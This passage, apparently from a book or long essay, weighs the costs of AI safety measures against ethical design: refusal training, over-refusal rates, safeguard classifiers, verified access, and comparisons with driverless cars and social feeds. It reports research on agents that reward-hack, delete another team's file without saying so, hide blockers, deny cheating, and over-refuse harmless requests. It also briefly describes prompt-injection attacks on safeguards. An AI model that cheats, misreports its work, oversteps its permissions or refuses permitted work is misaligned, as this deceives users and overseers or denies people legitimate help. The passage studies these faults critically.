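Models that reason at length in writing before they answer can lose far more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary model on worked solutions to hard problems. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version, every refusal was curt and came after the same short piece of reasoning. In the other, each refusal came after a long chain of reasoning about the question.

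They then tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME), doctoral-level science questions (GPQA) and broader mathematics problems (MATH500). To measure safety, they asked the models 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model judge the answers. The last two rows of the table show alternatives, each applied to the reasoning model.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
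|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then curt refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then reasoned refusals | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Ten minutes of training on curt refusals, using eight H200 chips, nearly eliminated the model's harmful answers but left it worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. Every refusal example contained only brief reasoning, so the model probably learned to reason less about everything, including mathematics.

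Training on reasoned refusals prevented about 30 harmful answers for every 100 harmful questions and lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points, or about 0.24 points for each answer prevented. Training on curt refusals instead prevented another 30 and lowered accuracy by a further 23.8 points, or about 0.8 points for each. As with the invented designs for sorting patients' messages, the last improvements in safety came with the largest losses. The exact rates are uncertain, partly because the AIME has only 30 problems, so a fall from 40% to 30% means three fewer correct answers.

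The measure of harm is also rough. One of the researchers' examples of a harmful question is what "the f word" is in Spanish, which a language student might well want to know. The reasoning model worked out the answer after hundreds of words of reasoning. The version trained on reasoned refusals also answered, but got the word wrong, so on this question the training made the model less capable without making it safer.

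Something similar happened on a larger scale with LIMO, another reasoning model built from the same original. Training on reasoned refusals lowered its GPQA score from 49.5% to 41.4% without making it safer; its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lost only one point on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%.

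Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's model lost so little because a larger DeepSeek model had written the reasoned refusals, so the examples resembled its own writing and learning from them required smaller changes. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* applies the same idea by refining safety examples to fit the model that will learn from them. The paper also mentions evidence that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better balance between safety and reasoning ability, and a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse.

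The SafeChain paper, which introduced the collection of reasoned refusals, reported that training on them improved some reasoning scores. Huang and colleagues, however, found losses on all three tests and concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable. They limited this conclusion to models that developers first train to reason and then train to be safe. Their safety stage contained no reasoning problems, so nothing in it rewarded the model for keeping its earlier skills.

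### Does reasoning make a model less safe?

Reasoning training caused the largest increase in harmful answers in the study, from 16.7% to 60.4%. The worked solutions taught the model to persist until it had an answer, but not when to stop. Sun and colleagues add that a long chain of thought can drift towards helping with a harmful request, and can contain dangerous details even if the final answer is a refusal. Training a model to be more capable can thus create much of the danger that safety training later has to remove.

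Of the three reasoning models, the one with the highest GPQA score gave the most harmful answers, and the one with the lowest gave the fewest. Three models derived from the same original are too few to establish a rule, and a wider comparison suggests the opposite. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks 32 models by how often attacks on them succeed, and the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI. The paper attributes their safety to their ability to reason and reflect before answering.

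A ranking like this cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of good safety training, because the models came from different companies. But it shows that a model can reason and still be safer than most others. The same paper warns that later training, and training a small model to imitate a larger one, may weaken safety unless developers treat safety as an explicit constraint or a main objective.

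We also have some reason to think that training can change a model's refusals without affecting much else. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the "shallow alignment hypothesis", which holds that some kinds of later training change refusals more easily than knowledge and reasoning. Researchers have found small components linked to refusals in particular models. If refusals depend mostly on such components, careful training might adjust them without affecting the model's mathematical ability. The survey cautions that this evidence covers selected models and does not show that safety is just a filter added at the end.

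### Removing the part that conflicts

Sun and colleagues try to prevent the tax during training. Their method, SAVeR², trains a model on harmful requests and ordinary reasoning problems at the same time. For a harmful request, a grading model checks whether the reasoning considers if the request is harmful, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice as well as refusing.

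At each step, training produces two gradients. One says how to change the parameters to make the model safer, and the other how to make it better at reasoning. If the two partly point in opposite directions, following the safety gradient makes reasoning worse. SAVeR² removes the opposing part before it changes the model. With *s* for the safety gradient and *r* for the reasoning gradient, the corrected safety gradient is:

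*s* − [min(0, *s*·*r*) / ‖*r*‖²] × *r*

The product *s*·*r* comes from multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. It is negative when the gradients conflict. If it is zero or positive, the minimum is zero and the safety gradient does not change.

For example, a model with only two parameters might have a reasoning gradient *r* of (0, 1) and a safety gradient of (3, −1). Reasoning improves when the second parameter rises, but the safety gradient would lower it. The dot product of the two gradients is 3 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, and the length of *r* is 1, so the formula adds (0, 1) to the safety gradient. The corrected gradient, (3, 0), changes the first parameter as much as before and leaves the second unchanged.

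Safety lost little here, because the gradient kept about 95% of its length. If it had been (1, −3), the correction would have left (1, 0), less than a third of the original length. The method therefore works like an ethical constraint in reverse, protecting reasoning and cutting back safety training when the two aims really conflict.

To keep more of the safety gradient, the researchers prefer reasoning problems that conflict with it least. This makes the safety training more effective, but the skills that conflict most with safety then have the least influence on what the method protects. The guarantee is exact only for extremely small steps. Real steps are larger and can still do some harm, but Sun and colleagues prove that this harm stays within a limit that shrinks as the steps get smaller.

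They tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and compared it with other ways of making the model safe. STAR-1 trains a model on examples of careful reasoning about safety. TARS and Alpha-Align use reinforcement learning, as does PPO, a standard algorithm that they ran with a single reward for safe answers.

| Version of the model | Average safety score | Average general ability |
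|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0 | 65.5 |
| STAR-1 | 82.8 | 61.5 |
| TARS | 73.0 | 63.5 |
| Alpha-Align | 67.8 | 60.0 |
| PPO | 83.5 | 62.1 |
| SAVeR² | 92.8 | 64.8 |

SAVeR² did better than every alternative on both counts, so the others are dominated designs by these measures. Its average tax of 0.7 points is small enough to be chance, but "effectively eliminating the safety tax" overstates the result for programming. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a hard programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Small gains on three of the other tests made up for less than half of this loss, and the average spreads the rest over five tests.

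Results were similar at other sizes. General ability rose slightly in the models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. In DeepSeek's full model, which has 671 billion, the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

The projection seems to account for only part of this success. Without it, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH500 instead of 93.1%, and 32.5% on LiveCodeBench instead of 33.7%. Even with no reasoning problems in the mixture, it scored 90.6% on MATH500, compared with 92.8% before safety training. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, curt refusals had cut the same score almost in half. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but the way a model learns to refuse probably matters more than the gradient projection. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which is consistent with the suspicion that unfamiliar examples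 cause most of the loss.

### Where the cost reappeared

The tests of general ability consist of problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Few of these problems look dangerous, so the tests can't show whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a fault called over-refusal. Sun and colleagues tested for over-refusal separately.

| Version of the model | Harmless requests refused | Average on two safety tests |
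|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1 |
| SAVeR² | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with countermeasure | 22.3% | 96.1 |

Without a countermeasure, SAVeR² made the model refuse nearly half of these harmless requests, although it kept its score in mathematics. The definition of the safety tax leaves out these refusals, even though the model's reasoning ability is no help to a user whose question it refuses.

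The countermeasure also trains the model on harmless requests that look dangerous. The model learns to check them for harm in the same way, conclude that there is none, and answer. This more than halved the false refusals and lowered the safety score by about three points. The model still refused harmless requests nearly five times as often as it had before safety training. It refused 39% of the requests in the hardest of the three harmless test sets, although the added examples came from the same collection as that set.

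The version without the countermeasure produced the safety average of 92.8 and the general ability score of 64.8, as its identical scores on the shared safety tests show. A developer therefore can't expect one model to achieve both the 92.8 and the 22.3%.

SafeChain caused the fewest false refusals but improved safety the least. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* lists RealSafe-R1, which trains on carefully filtered safety reasoning, as one of the methods that reduce the safety tax, yet RealSafe-R1 refused almost two thirds of the harmless requests. No version in the table is best on both measures, so developers still have to decide how many harmless requests they are willing to refuse in order to prevent one more harmful answer.

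### Over-refusal from the user's side

To measure over-refusal, researchers write harmless questions that sound dangerous. XSTest, a well-known collection that Sun and colleagues also used, has 250 of them. One is how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. XSTest also includes 200 questions that a model should refuse, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

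These tests exaggerate how often a model refuses ordinary users, since most real requests contain no alarming words. A false-refusal rate of 22% on such a test does not mean that the model refuses 22% of its users. But the users it does refuse are unlikely to be a random sample. Nurses ask about overdoses and novelists ask about murder, so a model that reacts to such words is much less useful to them than the average suggests. A woman seeking advice about a violent partner may also have nowhere better to ask.

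Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and that failing to help usually has a downside, even when it is justified. Under the constitution, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best way to answer them all. One dangerous person in a million can justify refusing everybody if the possible harm is great enough, but Claude can help even when most of the people asking mean harm if the damage they could do is slight.

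The reasoning behind this view is sound, although a company that sells answers has a commercial interest in it. It treats a refusal as a decision with consequences for particular people, and it makes the right threshold for refusing depend on the harm at stake. But applying it requires knowing how many of the people asking a given question are dangerous, which developers mostly have to guess.

OpenAI had previously trained its models to judge a user's request and then either comply fully or refuse. In August 2025, it introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5 to avoid that choice. This training scores the model's answer instead, penalising unsafe content according to its severity and otherwise rewarding the model for being as helpful as it can, including by offering a safer alternative.

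The difference matters most for dual-use knowledge. Someone who asks for the exact electrical details of igniting fireworks may be preparing a display or a bomb. A model that has to guess the person's intention will get one of these cases wrong. A safe completion can explain how professionals approach the task, point to the manufacturer's instructions and leave out the figures. OpenAI reported that this approach made models safer and more helpful, both in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with its predecessor o3. It also reported that the remaining unsafe answers were less serious.

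The person preparing the display still doesn't get the figures. This is a smaller loss than a flat refusal, and for many questions the general explanation may be all the user wanted. But an expert who already knows the general explanation was asking only for the missing detail.

### What classifiers add

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a second model that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The main model loses no capability because it is not retrained, but the system needs more computation, and the classifier blocks some harmless requests by mistake.

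In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers against 10,000 artificial attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and increased computation by 23.7%. A later design, published in January 2026, refused about one ordinary request in 2,000 and needed far less computation.

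Even such low rates can mean that nearly everyone a classifier stops is innocent. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. It then stops about 4,000 harmless requests, or 42 for each dangerous one it catches. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises wherever dangerous requests are rare. Whether 42 is too many depends on how much harm the dangerous request could do, which is far greater for a virus than for a rude joke.

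A classifier can send a flagged request to another model instead of ending the conversation. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged requests. In the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had set these safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They took effect in under 5% of sessions on average, counting both harmless requests and those they were meant to catch.

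People who asked biology questions had particular trouble. In Anthropic's tests, an August update reduced switches to a weaker model on these questions by about 85% (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The announcement mentions people who wanted to understand their symptoms or laboratory results, so the earlier version had apparently been giving some patients a weaker model's answer unnecessarily. Such a large improvement within two months suggests that much of the original loss of functionality came from an imprecise classifier rather than from safety itself.

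In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that new cybersecurity safeguards mistakenly blocked 60% fewer harmless requests. Part of the drop came from a rule change that allowed the new model, unlike the old one, to look for weaknesses in software. That part is not evidence that the classifier became better at recognising danger.

The count also leaves out some blocked harmless work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model defines a false positive as a use that the classifier was not intended to block. It says the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, so the classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses on purpose. A security tester whose legitimate request falls within that margin loses the model's help with it, but the block is not counted as a false positive.

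Users should at least know when a safeguard has changed their answer. Otherwise they may rely on a deliberately weakened answer instead of looking elsewhere, as they could after a refusal. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised Anthropic because some safeguards at the June launch altered the model's behaviour on questions about AI research without telling the user. Within days, the company replaced them with a classifier like those for other subjects, though the writer thought trust had already suffered.

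### One model with two levels of access

A developer often can't tell from the text alone whether a question about a software flaw comes from a defender or an attacker. Checking who is asking can provide better evidence. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* presented two products that are "the same underlying model" with different safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's safety report, also describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference.

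| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The general public, through paid plans, and developers | Security teams and life scientists whom Anthropic has vetted |
| Safeguards for cybersecurity and biology | Strict | More permissive |
| How to get access | Subscribe or pay for use | Apply to a verification programme |
| Starting price per million tokens | $8 for input, $40 for output | The same |

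According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, safeguards in most of Anthropic's applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5. Developers who build their own products on the model must set up this rerouting themselves. Teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards.

Because the two products share one set of parameters, the difference between their scores estimates fairly directly how much performance the safeguards take away. In the previous versions, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that the 66 tasks covered subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and that none was on cybersecurity. The safeguards mistook some of the tasks for hacking, and a weaker model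 had to finish them.

Anthropic attributed the gap to an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards. paddo calls the gap real, citing a standard error of about two points for each score, but this is a little too confident. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be nearly three points, so chance could explain a good part of the 5.1-point gap.

For the newer pair, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a test of scientific research, and again attributes the difference to the safeguards. The standard error on this test was about four points for the previous versions, so a gap of 0.7 points is too small to distinguish from zero. Nor does it show that the loss has fallen from 5.1 points, because that figure came from a different test. Outside the restricted fields, though, the average user appears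 to lose very little to the present safeguards.

In those fields the loss is large and deliberate. A biologist who uses Fable for research will often receive an answer from an older model. Anthropic can restore the missing ability for people it trusts because it keeps the parameters on its own computers, unlike Moonshot, which published its model.

Passing requests to a weaker model can also reduce safety. In one set of tests, an automated attacker hid malicious instructions in material the model would read, and the safeguards moved 64% of requests from Fable 5.1 to a fallback model. According to paddo, every successful attack was on an answer from a fallback model, and none succeeded against the 2,826 answers Fable gave itself. The safeguards presumably passed on the most dangerous requests, so the two groups were not equally hard to answer safely. But Anthropic's own assessment also found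 the public product slightly less well behaved than Mythos alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

The safeguards also reduce privacy somewhat. By default, Anthropic keeps user data from either model for 30 days to check for misuse. It is introducing a system that leaves business customers' data on their own computers and runs the checks there, which would give them both monitoring and confidentiality. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without data retention, so for them the company has put confidentiality ahead of monitoring.

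Verified access also helps only those who can pass verification. At first, Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was working with the US government to admit others. The programmes have since grown, but they are for organisations. An amateur who finds flaws in free software and reports them to its maintainers may do the same work as a company's security team but have no organisation to apply on their behalf.

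## When does behaving ethically make a system work better?

An ethical requirement is more likely to improve a system when it protects the people who use it. Someone who asks an AI agent to repair a program wants a working program, so an agent that fakes the repair fails at its job as well as deceiving its user. Anthropic's safeguards, by contrast, withhold some help from users to protect other people, so those users lose something.

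Driverless cars and social media feeds may offer similar gains, and companies often say that ethical products earn trust and therefore customers. In each case, though, something other than ethical design might explain the benefit.

### Agents that fake their work

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes the check on a task without doing what the task was for. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It shows how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

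The table shows seven of the 20 models Gray Swan tested. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
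| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

An agent that tampers with the program scoring its work has not done the work, so here honesty and function coincide almost by definition. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that a model that cheats can appear to have an ability it lacks. Asking the model may not reveal the cheating. The institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked.

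Gray Swan also counts agents that cross a boundary they should have respected, and these agents may do the work very well. An agent that uses a colleague's password without permission to finish a report on time still delivers a real report. An agent that refuses to cheat in this way will sometimes achieve less.

### What the cheating rates can show

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance, but we can't determine its cause from the tracker. The models differ in size, training data and age, as well as in whatever their developers did about honesty. The developer alone doesn't explain the gap, since Google's three models in the table range from 8% to almost 63%. A cheating rate also doesn't measure how much useful work an agent completes. To find out whether honesty makes an agent more useful, researchers would have to change only its honesty and let users judge the results.

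Low rates may also be partly an effect of testing. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Cheating is also difficult to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that researchers usually rely on people or other language models to spot it, and both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in a task so that software can detect automatically when an agent uses one. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm every case of cheating it reported but says its tool may have missed others.

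Users' experience of GPT-6.2 Astra has been worse than its score suggests. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz reports mostly negative feedback and thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is one commentator's reading of scattered opinions, but it suggests that a model can almost never cheat in 25 scenarios and still disappoint people in ways those scenarios don't cover.

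Experiments that change only an agent's circumstances give better evidence of cause. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Cheating also carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

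A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and a company can make a fairly honest model cheat by organising its agents badly. The experiments also support preventing cheating rather than correcting it afterwards, because rejecting a cheat does little good once other agents have seen it. They don't measure whether a team that never cheats produces better work. Such a team probably does when the visible tests are a poor substitute for the real task, but perhaps not when the tests are thorough.

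The best evidence of harm to users outside the laboratory comes from Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, which gathers 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, sorted by a language model. About a fifth describe damage that was hard or impossible to repair. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate how often agents misbehave without knowing how many tasks went well. Only 6% of the reports concern reward hacking, while 43% concern overeager agents, so many users apparently suffer less from faked work than from agents that do more than they wanted.

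### Obstacles left out of the report

An agent can also mislead its user by omission. Suppose a firm asks an agent for its total sales for the year, but the file for March is missing. The agent is still useful if it adds up the other 11 months and reports that March is missing. If it doesn't mention the gap, the firm gets a wrong total that looks right, which may be worse than no total.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles of this kind than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this fault "blocker deception". On most other alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as the old one, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table was therefore worse than GPT-6 Astra at admitting what had stopped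 it, so developers cannot assume that improving one kind of honesty will improve the others.

By adding instructions, OpenAI substantially reduced how often Codex, its coding agent, failed to mention obstacles. This comes closer to showing cause than a comparison between companies does, because the instructions changed how the same models behaved. The instructions also take little work to add, and they lead the agent to tell users things they need to know. The likely drawback is clutter, since an agent that reports every slow download and misspelt file name would bury important problems, such as a missing month of data, among trivial ones. OpenAI's result doesn't show how much time or money the added openness saved users.

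### Driverless cars

A taxi passenger wants to arrive uninjured, so safety is part of a driverless taxi's job. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, announced in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles and adds that the gap was wider for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

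The human figure is an estimate, since no group of people drove the same streets at the same hours, and Loupia advises some caution about the method. But TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study, linked to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found fewer crashes for Waymo. Over roughly 50 million miles, the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, or 68% fewer. The two percentages may count different kinds of crash, so they don't necessarily conflict. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

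It is harder to say how much of this safety comes from ethical design. A computer does not drink, get tired or look at its phone, so almost any competent driverless car would avoid some crashes that people cause. Waymo attributes its record partly to deliberate choices. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that safety is the reason behind each of its design lessons, the first being that a car needs other kinds of sensor besides cameras. That explanation is plausible, but to test it the company would have to compare its cars with a cheaper version that had fewer sensors, rather than with human drivers.

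The limits of the record became clear in November 2026, when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car had collided with anything. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

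The ban and the 82% can both be justified. An average over 271 million miles, most of them uneventful, is weak evidence of how a car behaves in situations it rarely meets. Cars that can't handle closed lanes have to stay away from them to be safe, so passengers lost the quickest route for some journeys. Safety improves a taxi service as long as the taxi still goes where people want to go, but restrictions beyond that point make the service less useful.

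### Social media feeds

Most large social networks rank posts by predicted engagement, or how likely a user is to click, like, reply or share. This earns advertising money, but it serves users only if they want more of whatever they react to. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they collected the posts that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest for each of about 800 American users, along with the most recent posts from accounts each user followed. They then asked the users whether they wanted to see posts like these.

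Among political posts, 62% of those chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's posts and 38% of the chronological ones. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they wanted these posts less than those in the chronological feed.

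Overall, however, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. Engagement is a flawed measure of what people want, but ranking by it is apparently better than not ranking. The researchers also simulated a feed that ranked posts by what users said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more material that agreed with the user's own views. The simulation used posts already collected, and the researchers did not test the new feed on users over time. People may also tell a researcher that they dislike angry posts because that answer sounds better.

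*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on real feeds. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers used X (formerly Twitter) through a browser extension. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, then moved them down the feed for some users and up for others. Control groups kept their usual ranking.

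Users who saw less of this material became about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became about two points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in the American population. Because feeds were assigned at random, the ranking almost certainly caused the difference. It is unclear whether the effect lasts beyond the experiment.

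The effect on engagement was mixed. People with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and looked at fewer posts, but they liked a larger share of what they saw. Advertising businesses earn money mainly from the time users spend. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, found a clearer loss when they hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements, although their own posts also became less toxic.

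These feeds probably worked better for people who open X to keep up with the news without getting angry. People who enjoy political fights may disagree, and the volunteers had not asked to feel warmer towards their opponents. The feeds worked slightly worse for the network's owner, because it sells attention.

### Does ethical design earn trust?

A company might accept such a loss if people trusted it more and stayed longer as a result. Surveys offer some support for this. In Cisco's *2024 Consumer Privacy Survey*, 75% of respondents said they would not buy from an organisation they did not trust with their data. But Cisco sells security products, and respondents can say this without having to act on it.

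People don't consistently act on their concern for privacy. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' email addresses. Many more students gave real addresses when offered a free pizza, including some who had said they cared about privacy. But in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2011), people shopped online with their own money, and when search results clearly showed how well each shop protected privacy, some paid about 60 cents extra for an item costing about $15 to buy from a more protective shop. So people will sometimes pay for privacy, at least if they can see which product offers it and the difference in price is small.

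In the best sales experiment on ethical products, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (*Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, 2015) put either a Fair Trade label or a meaningless one on the same coffees in 26 American supermarkets. The Fair Trade label raised sales by almost 10%. Raising the price of the more expensive coffee by 8% left its sales steady, but raising the price of the cheaper one by 9% cut its sales by 30%. An ethical product can thus attract customers and still lose many of them over a small price increase. Comparable experiments with AI products seem to be rare, and a chatbot's honesty is harder to label convincingly than Fair Trade coffee.

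The evidence is better for giving users some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people to predict students' test scores and let them choose between a statistical model and their own judgment. People were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly, and they made better predictions as a result. Human agency, one of Dainow and Brey's six values, therefore increased both use and performance. Performance improved because people were more willing to use the model, which would have done better still without their adjustments.

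Many people already use AI without trusting it. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. These are self-reports, but they make it doubtful that a company must earn people's trust before they will use its product. People may use it because their employer requires it or because it is convenient.

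Users can also reward the wrong behaviour with their trust. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had about 1,600 people talk to chatbots about personal conflicts or read chatbots' advice on them. People rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, although it left them less willing to make peace with the other person. Those are stated intentions, but OpenAI had a similar experience with a real product in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the update flattered users too much. The company later said that the users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it.

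### Who gains and who pays

An honest coding agent benefits its user at once, and the developer can charge for it. With feeds and flattery, the benefit and the bill often go to different people. Suppose a network earns the same amount for every hour people spend on it, and a kinder feed cuts each user's time by a share *t*. To earn as much as before, it needs its number of users to grow by:

*t* / (1 − *t*)

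If time per user falls by 5%, the network needs 5.3% more users to make up the lost time, and if it falls by 20%, it needs 25% more. Better feeds might attract users or keep them from leaving, but a firm that relies only on experiments of ten days or six weeks won't detect any loyalty that builds up over years.

Sometimes one company adopts an ethical constraint and other companies bear most of the cost. In 2021 Apple began to require apps on its phones to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many users refused. Meta, which owns Facebook, told investors it estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Meta had campaigned against the rule, but the loss was clearly large. Small businesses that relied on targeted advertisements also suffered, because it became harder to find likely customers. Apple could offer its customers more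 privacy at little cost to itself because it makes most of its money from selling devices and services.

A developer can also bear the loss itself. The New York Times reported that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model behaved deceptively and did not meet the company's safety standards (summarised in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*). The cancellation spared users an agent that might have misled them, but OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned. It may have recovered some of that money with GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, though customers who needed a better model in October had to wait or buy one from a competitor.

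## What can design not settle, and what do law and repair add?

OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because it controlled the model and had its own standards to judge it by. Designers often have less control, because other companies may supply a system's parts or decide how to use it. People may also disagree about which values the system should serve. Critics of ethics by design think these problems limit what engineers can achieve, and some want to rely more on the law.

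### Who chooses the values?

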